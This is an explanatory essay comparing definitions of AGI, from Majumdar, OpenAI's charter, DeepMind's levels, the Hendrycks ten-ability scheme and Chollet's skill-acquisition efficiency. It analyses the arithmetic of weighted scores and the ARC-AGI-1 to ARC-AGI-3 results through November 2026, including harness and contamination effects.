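Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a task distribution (how likely each task is to come up). Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, quick learning, robustness and well-judged confidence. Whether an agent meets them depends on the set of tasks, the distribution over that set, the scoring method and the resource budget. To meet the breadth condition, for example, an agent must succeed on at least a stated share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

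The same agent can therefore pass under one distribution and fail under another. Majumdar's proof uses one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. For example, a system that translates well but cannot fold laundry passes the breadth condition when every task drawn is a translation and fails when every task is laundry. This is correct, and the coin game and maze example shows the same thing about Υ. But the conclusion follows directly from defining AGI by the share of tasks an agent passes, since that share depends on which tasks are drawn, so someone who defines AGI in another way need not accept it.

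Majumdar also concludes that no definition of AGI can be independent of the distribution, but this does not follow. One of the paper's theorems shows that the lowest average an agent can get under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. An agent that passes every task in the set therefore passes under every distribution over that set. Majumdar sets such worst-case standards aside because they may be unattainable and because adding one impossible task would make every agent fail. Those are good reasons to prefer another standard, but they do not make this one incoherent. It depends on which tasks are in the set, but not on how often they come up. Hernández-Orallo's fully general agent meets a standard of the same kind, in which a task's difficulty determines whether it is in the set.

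Several of the paper's other claims are stronger than its proofs. According to Majumdar, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make an agent lose its status. Suppose the breadth condition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on 1%. The agent would fail the condition only if at least four percentage points of the distribution moved onto tasks it cannot do. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for an agent already at the limit. The theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. It implies that an agent fails the condition if a disturbance harms its performance on any share of tasks, but the condition explicitly allows harm on some share, so the result holds only when the allowed share is zero.

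The claim that no program could correctly certify every AGI relies on Rice's theorem that no program can decide every question about what other programs will eventually do. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. With a finite set of tasks, an evaluator could run an agent on each one until it reached those limits and then count the successes. This might take a great deal of computation, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

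Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive category errors. Many are vague, but a forecaster can fix that by listing the tasks and the pass mark. People who disagree about the weights can also check whether the choice changes the ranking of the agents they are comparing. If one agent earned 0.6 in both the coin game and the maze, and another earned 0.4 in both, the first would score higher on those two environments combined with either reference machine.

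## Performance across the range of human abilities

Most definitions of AGI avoid the problem of weighting every possible task by considering only tasks that people can do. This leaves far fewer tasks than Legg and Hutter's infinite set of environments, and human performance provides a pass mark. Evaluators still have to decide which people to compare the machine with, which tasks to include and how much each task counts.

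### Work that people pay for

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 吴 (2026) points out that such a system has to do a wide range of work better than people and largely on its own. It does not need consciousness, emotions or a human way of thinking.

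Employers already judge work, so the charter's definition relies on something people know how to assess. But economic value depends on prices. When most people worked on the land, a fleet of autonomous machines that ploughed, sowed and harvested would have come close to meeting the definition. A system could also stop counting as an AGI because it had succeeded. Suppose desk work makes up 60% of the value of all work and a system does all of it better than any person. The price of desk work then falls to almost nothing, and most of what people still pay for is nursing, building and cooking, which the system cannot do. The system is as capable as before, but it no longer outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

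The charter makes no exception for physical work, but many people who use the term AGI exclude it. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions stopped covering physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later of any task a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

GDPval, OpenAI's set of self-contained work tasks, is the closest thing to a direct test of the charter's definition. The technology site DevStyler reports that GPT-5.4 won or tied on 83.0% of the tasks, which span 44 occupations, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. That score is high, but it includes ties, which are not outperformance, and self-contained tasks show little about whether a system could run a project for months without help.

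### Levels of performance and breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems by performance and generality. The performance levels rise from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". An emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Generality separates systems built for a particular task from those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

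The higher grades compare a system with skilled adults. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a competent AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of them, an expert AGI reaches the 90th, and a superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of 2023 as emerging AGI, and Todd reports that their 2025 update did not raise the best models to competent.

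Having two axes clears up some disagreements. A person who says the first chatbots were AGI and a person who says today's models are not may agree that the models are general, but disagree about how well a general system must perform to count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that Morris and colleagues considered "Competent AGI" the level closest to most earlier uses of the term.

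However, Scientific American points out that the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the human skill levels. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". Without these details, two evaluators could follow the scheme faithfully and grade the same model differently.

The comparison with skilled adults also sets a standard that almost no single person could meet. People skilled at translation are mostly not skilled at accounting, so to count as competent at both, a system has to match the median translator at one and the median accountant at the other. Todd defends the comparison by arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. That is a good reason to use it when asking whether machines can replace workers, but as a requirement for general intelligence it would exclude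 nearly every human being.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and is at least as good at each of them. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and these into dozens of narrow ones.

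Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
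| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
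| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each of these scores is the sum of smaller ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which requires discovering an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback alone. Its zero for memory storage means it could not, for example, reliably remember the name of someone introduced to it the day before.

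The definition is a list of task descriptions with examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect evaluators to use the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder to game than a fixed set of questions, but it also leaves room for judgement, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. In August 2026, their website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score describes a model that several later generations have overtaken.

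### Whether people would pass

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which is much rarer than having a college degree.

A lower standard would still exclude most people if it applied to every ability at once. Suppose the pass mark for each of the ten abilities is the median adult's score. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 (and scores followed a normal distribution), only about one adult in eleven would pass, so failing this test would not distinguish a machine from most adults.

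Some people also lack one of the ten abilities entirely. Someone born deaf cannot do most of the auditory tasks. Musser mentions people who can no longer speak or understand words because of brain damage but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. They would score badly on reading and writing, yet few people would say they had lost their general intelligence. These cases suggest that full marks are not necessary for general intelligence, though they may be enough to show that a system has it.

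The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. Young children's minds are still changing so much that they learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, adds that intelligence tests reflect what a culture values at the time. Schoolchildren today learn calculus and programming, which almost nobody could do a few hundred years ago, but they know much less about growing food. Lupyan does not conclude that they are more intelligent than their ancestors.

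Gopnik's example is a strong objection to the idea of one ability that is best for everything. It is a weaker objection to general intelligence in the loose sense of competence across a wide range of tasks, because a five-year-old and a forty-year-old both have much of that competence, in different proportions. Lupyan's point is harder to dismiss for anyone who takes a well-educated adult as the standard, because such an adult in 1700 would have had a different education from one today, and a machine that matched one might not match the other.

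### One profile, two verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they say that other weightings could be reasonable. The choice doesn't affect which systems meet their pass mark of 100%, because a system can reach it only by getting full marks on every ability included in the score. The weights matter when someone claims that a system with obvious gaps is still good enough.

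GPT-5's profile shows how much they can matter. The first four abilities in the table are the ones that schools teach and examine most, and GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 available points on them, or 90%. On the other six, it got 21 of 60, or 35%. If *w* is the total weight of the first four, the overall score is

90*w* + 35(1 − *w*).

Suppose two evaluators agree on a pass mark of 65%. One thinks general intelligence means breadth and weights all ten abilities equally, so the first four abilities' share of the weight, *w*, is 0.4 and GPT-5 fails with 57%. The other wants to know whether the model has the general intelligence that written work requires. She gives the first four abilities 70% of the weight and each of the others 5%, so GPT-5 passes with 73.5%. GPT-5 reaches the pass mark when *w* is about 0.55.

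Both choices are defensible. The first evaluator can argue that school subjects are a small part of what a mind does, and the second can argue that a colleague who communicates only in writing doesn't need a sense of rhythm. Testing GPT-5 further would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on its scores.

### Whether strengths can make up for a missing ability

Any weighted average lets a high score in one area make up for a low one elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is a mistake, because reasoning depends on memory and perception, and a complex system can do no more than its weakest essential part allows. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages that increasingly punish imbalance:

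M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. A system that scores 50% on each of two abilities gets 50% whatever the value of *p*. One that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on the other gets 50% with the ordinary average, 30% with the geometric mean and 18% with the harmonic mean.

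GPT-5's ordinary average in Fourati's data is 58%, one point higher than the total in the table above, and its geometric mean is 16%. Fourati prefers a measure that averages M(*p*) over all *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

The zero for memory storage causes most of this drop and makes the exact numbers hard to interpret. Because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. The published 16% is consistent with a constant of one millionth of full marks. With a constant of one hundredth, the geometric mean would be about 39%. Raising memory storage from 0% to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean to about 55%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% depending on the version. But this resemblance is weak support, because percentages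 on different tests are not in the same units.

Hendrycks and colleagues share the underlying worry. They say a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also distrust "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to work around a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store memories may reread an enormous record of earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

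People use workarounds too. Someone with a poor memory can keep a diary, and most employers would not mind if it worked. Wu similarly points out that, in practice, AI systems always run with some combination of memory, tools and other software. Whether a workaround is good enough depends on the task, so it cannot be judged from a low score for unaided memory or a high average score. Testing it requires giving the system work that lasts for weeks.

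### The case that machines have already qualified

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could by then do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view and explained it to Musser in September 2026. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to learn a great deal about the world. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Users are not limited to a fixed list of requests, and the model can call on other programs for tasks it does poorly.

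This argument is about generality and has little to do with skill. The elementary mistakes made by the models of 2023 would not count against it, just as a child's mistakes in arithmetic do not make the child a specialist. Its weak point is the inference from being able to attempt any request to being competent at a wide range of them, because a model that answered every question badly would also be open-ended.

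Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. He would expect it to be much more compact than people, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. People don't meet that standard either, so it describes something beyond human-level intelligence. His point about learning from less is a more serious challenge, and some researchers make it their whole definition of intelligence. Ben Goertzel told Musser that even GPT-6 Astra only did faster what he could have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Matching Goertzel's abilities is still a considerable achievement by human standards.

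Chen and colleagues' 2026 article in *Nature* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller argument, which relies on a cascade of increasingly demanding tests rather than any single one. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that a cascade is only as valid as its tests, and that it cannot establish general intelligence if the tiers measure different things or do not measure what people think they measure. One of their examples is ARC-AGI-2, on which systems that had mastered its predecessor scored only a few per cent. That example is now dated, because GPT-6 Astra has since mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3.

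This reply holds for some cascades but not all. Suppose that 90% of generally intelligent systems would pass each of three tests, and 30% of other systems would. Each pass multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 3. If the tests have unrelated flaws, three passes multiply the odds by 27, so three mediocre tests together provide strong evidence. But if the systems without general intelligence pass for a shared reason, such as having trained on similar questions, those that pass one test will also pass the others, and the second and third results add almost no evidence.

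Subasioglu and Subasioglu's stronger objection is that a test score mixes a system's capacity to learn with its exposure to the material, and outsiders cannot separate the two without knowing what was in the training data. People do not consider a competent adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject she has never come across. As evidence of exposure, they cite test questions found in training data. But exposure cannot be the whole explanation in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems, and training data cannot contain a proof that nobody has found. This is very good evidence of mathematical ability, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion also needs evidence of breadth.

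Aguilera Briones examined a simplified version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported it. The levels scheme, the ten-ability definition and definitions based on learning did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on whether machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and nobody else has repeated it. Aguilera Briones also argues that the claim sounds convincing because it takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from a definition that requires every ability and combines it with the much easier requirement of doing well on many tasks.

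### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented the remark alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but Brockman's own description was less precise. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was not unreasonable to feel that its era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

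Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrote that AGI had arrived and that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch, according to 吴.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus was one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but in this dispute he appealed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed for a bet. Forrester thinks several of those tasks would require superintelligence. It is fair to ask which of the two standards Marcus wants to apply, but his complaint about Huang does not depend on the answer, because Huang had not named a standard.

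A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra's results against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. These included Turing's imitation game, the ten tasks from the bet and the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. For the imitation game, the paper had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The society, a research association with its own conference and journal, concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists and that several proposed aspects of general intelligence remained untested in Astra.

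It also warned against adding together the abilities of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The discovery is therefore evidence of the unreleased model's abilities.

Astra's own results outside ARC-AGI-3 were uneven:

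| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

吴 interprets the pattern as showing that Astra comes close to people or surpasses them on tasks with clear rules and checkable answers, but often fails at long, vaguely specified work. That may well be right, but the percentages alone cannot show it, because a low score can result from a weak model or a hard test. DevStyler gives a human score of 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier version of the computer-use test, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%. The later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 65.7% on OSWorld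 2.0. Judging whether Astra's 72.6% or its 41.4% falls short of a human standard requires knowing how people do on the same tasks, and which people were tested.

The launch materials also left out the result most relevant to the charter, a GDPval score for Astra. In late October, the news site EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had not published one, which left open whether the model met OpenAI's own economic definition.

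*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as a new standard for professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested this model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. This test is closer to the charter's question than most benchmarks are, because the tasks were real jobs and an employer set the pass mark. But Epoch AI is a single, specialised employer, and most well-educated adults would probably fail its test too.

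## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills

Two employees may write equally good reports, one after a week in the job and the other after ten years. A manager who compares only the reports will rate them equally, but one who also knows their experience would probably give unfamiliar work to the first. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) bases a definition of intelligence on this difference. He treats skill as a product of intelligence, and measures intelligence by how little knowledge and practice a system needs to acquire a skill.

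### Two ways to buy skill

People have to learn chess, and they learn it with abilities that they can also use for other things, so skill at chess is a sign of intelligence in a person. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a chess machine would need the same abilities. Deep Blue did not need them, and Chollet writes that building it taught researchers little about human thought. He argues that a machine's skill does not show that it is intelligent, because its developers can "buy" skill in two ways.

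A program can perform well on a task because its designer built in prior knowledge. For example, an engineer can solve a puzzle from an IQ test and write a program that produces the solution. In Chollet's view, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's, and the program has no more intelligence than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

The other way is to add training data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, it takes the action stored with the most similar situation. With enough practice data it could play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike the ones it has stored. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters,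 and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He does not object to measuring skill when someone only wants the task done. A person who just wants a strong chess opponent need not care how the program became strong.

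### The definition

In simplified form, Chollet's measure of a system's intelligence on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system already has that helps with the task, and experience is the useful new information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. Chollet illustrates it with a program that learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

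The full definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)].

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and *ω* is the value of reaching it.
- *C* is a curriculum, meaning everything the system meets during training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that learns the task half the time gets about half the credit.
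- *P* is the share of the solution that the system already contains when training starts.
- *E* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a share of the solution.
- *GD* is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

Chollet measures these shares by the length of the shortest program, the quantity Legg and Hutter call *K*. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long. If writing that program takes only 900 more bits once the untrained system is given, *P* is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

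Suppose three systems learn this game and end up playing equally well, with *ω* × *θ* equal to 1. A learns quickly. B starts with the same priors as A but has to receive the same information many times. C's developer wrote most of the strategy into it beforehand.

| System | Priors (*P*) | Experience (*E*) | Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
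| B | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

A test of skill would rate all three the same. Ranking them by how few games they needed would put C first, because it had the least left to learn. Chollet's measure puts A first and rates C no higher than B. C's priors lower its score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less of the solution for C to work out.

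Block's lookup machine is an extreme version of C. It contains the whole solution from the start, so *GD* is 0 and its intelligence is 0. Unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, this one matches Block's verdict on the machine.

Nobody can calculate the new measure exactly either, because it relies on *K*. Using it also requires choosing tasks and deciding how much each is worth, which Chollet calls entirely subjective. He chooses tasks that matter to people and compares machines with humans. He wanted the measure to guide research and the design of better tests, and does not present it as the one true definition of intelligence.

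### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the same paper. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, then a single grid without its partner. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then draw the missing grid cell by cell. In one task, the solver has to extend a diagonal line until it meets a red obstacle and then make it bounce off.

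Every task has its own rule, and the puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically have this knowledge before they are four. The restriction is meant to put people and machines on an equal footing in prior knowledge, and the small number of examples limits their experience of each task.

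ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used harder rules, which may have several steps or involve symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the third test, reports that people took an average of about 30 seconds to solve a task in the first test and 300 seconds in the second.

The third test, released in March 2026, has 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The first two tests supplied all the information at the start, but in this one the player has to take actions to get it. ARC Prize could therefore count actions to measure how much experience a player needs.

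To score a system on a level, the human baseline's action count is divided by the system's, and the result is squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the time a system spends thinking does not affect its score.

ARC Prize and Chollet checked all three tests on people. Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited more than 400 untrained people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. For the games, it brought nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where they played for 90 minutes and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize again kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

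ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that each game could be finished by some people, though not necessarily by most. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so the slogan greatly overstated the gap between a typical person and frontier AI.

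### The scores from 2020 to November 2026

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Other systems scored higher for most of that time. The winning program in a 2020 contest reached about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, so its skill clearly came from its engineers' knowledge.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public practice tasks, but François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

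ARC-AGI-2 was a setback. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reported how badly the same approach did on the new puzzles. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro inside software that repeatedly improved its answers. ARC Prize's *Results* shows what happened in 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
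|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

When the third test came out in March, the best model scored 0.26%, or about 0.5% under the slightly more lenient scoring ARC Prize adopted in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. Language models took about six years to go from near-zero to near-perfect scores on the first test and less than six months on the third.

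Some of the progress on the first two tests probably came from training on many similar puzzles, which Chollet had warned could raise scores. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, and can repeat this millions of times. They think something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, but could not tell how much it raised the scores.

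### Which system scored 99.9%

The jump in September was partly due to a change of harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% on the standard harness. A fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement for two months.

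OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why the harness matters so much. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 pictures. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

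A harness can also contain the answer. When ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives this as a reason to use no special harness for official scores, arguing that an AGI would not need people to prepare it for each new task.

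OpenAI's adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games and any paying developer can use the same features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It considers the standard harness better for comparing models from different companies, and still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

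Testing with the adapter seems closer to the conditions in which people played. The testers in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, and we don't count that against their intelligence. The 99.9% therefore seems the better estimate of how well Astra learns a game, provided that "Astra" means the model together with its memory. The model alone, choosing its own notes, does considerably worse. The lower figure is the better guide to what Astra can do in a product without such a memory.

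### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize compared Astra's actions with those of people on each level, using a run with the adapter that scored 98.6%. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra did better than a typical successful player.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, its staff thought that even a machine that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for extending a part of the game to a certain length.

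These results are strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games quickly. They are weaker evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the number of actions reflects only the experience a player gets inside the game, while the definition also counts everything relevant the player had before starting. For a model, this includes whatever it learned in training that helps with such games, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's measure whether one calls it experience or priors.

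Astra might have beaten GPT-5.6 because it learns more from the same information, like system A in the card game example. Or it might have started with more relevant knowledge, like system C. Either advantage would lower its action counts, and both could have contributed.

ARC Prize took precautions against the second explanation. It kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them deliberately unlike the public ones. Its designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. These precautions make it hard to prepare for a particular game, but they do not prevent a developer from training a model on thousands of other invented games with hidden rules, which *ARC-AGI-3* identifies as a danger. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the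 training data.

People also bring more to the games than core knowledge. The testers were adults, and many must have played video games before. ARC Prize tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but its score leaves out both the testers' past experience and the model's training. A full comparison would have to include both, and nobody knows how to measure either.

### Data, computing and money

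Joscha Bach objects to training on the entire internet, which is experience that the games leave out of the denominator. Chollet's definition supports him only in part, because it counts only information that is relevant to the task. Having read a million recipes barely counts against a model when it plays a grid game. Bach has a stronger case when the tasks include most of what people do, because much of the internet is then relevant. A child learns to talk and argue from far fewer words than any leading language model has read.

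Bach also expects an intelligent system to be compact, but Chollet's formula has no term for size or computation. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency the definition could include, though in 2019 he thought information efficiency was the most useful for research.

People still complete the games at a much lower cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, or about $342 a game. Human testers were paid $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game tried, plus $5 for each game they completed. If they completed 42% of their games, as on the public set, each completed game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The gap is probably somewhat smaller, because people would complete fewer of the harder private games.

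ARC Prize also worked out that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. That figure is a poor comparison with Astra's bill, which also covers chips, staff and profit.

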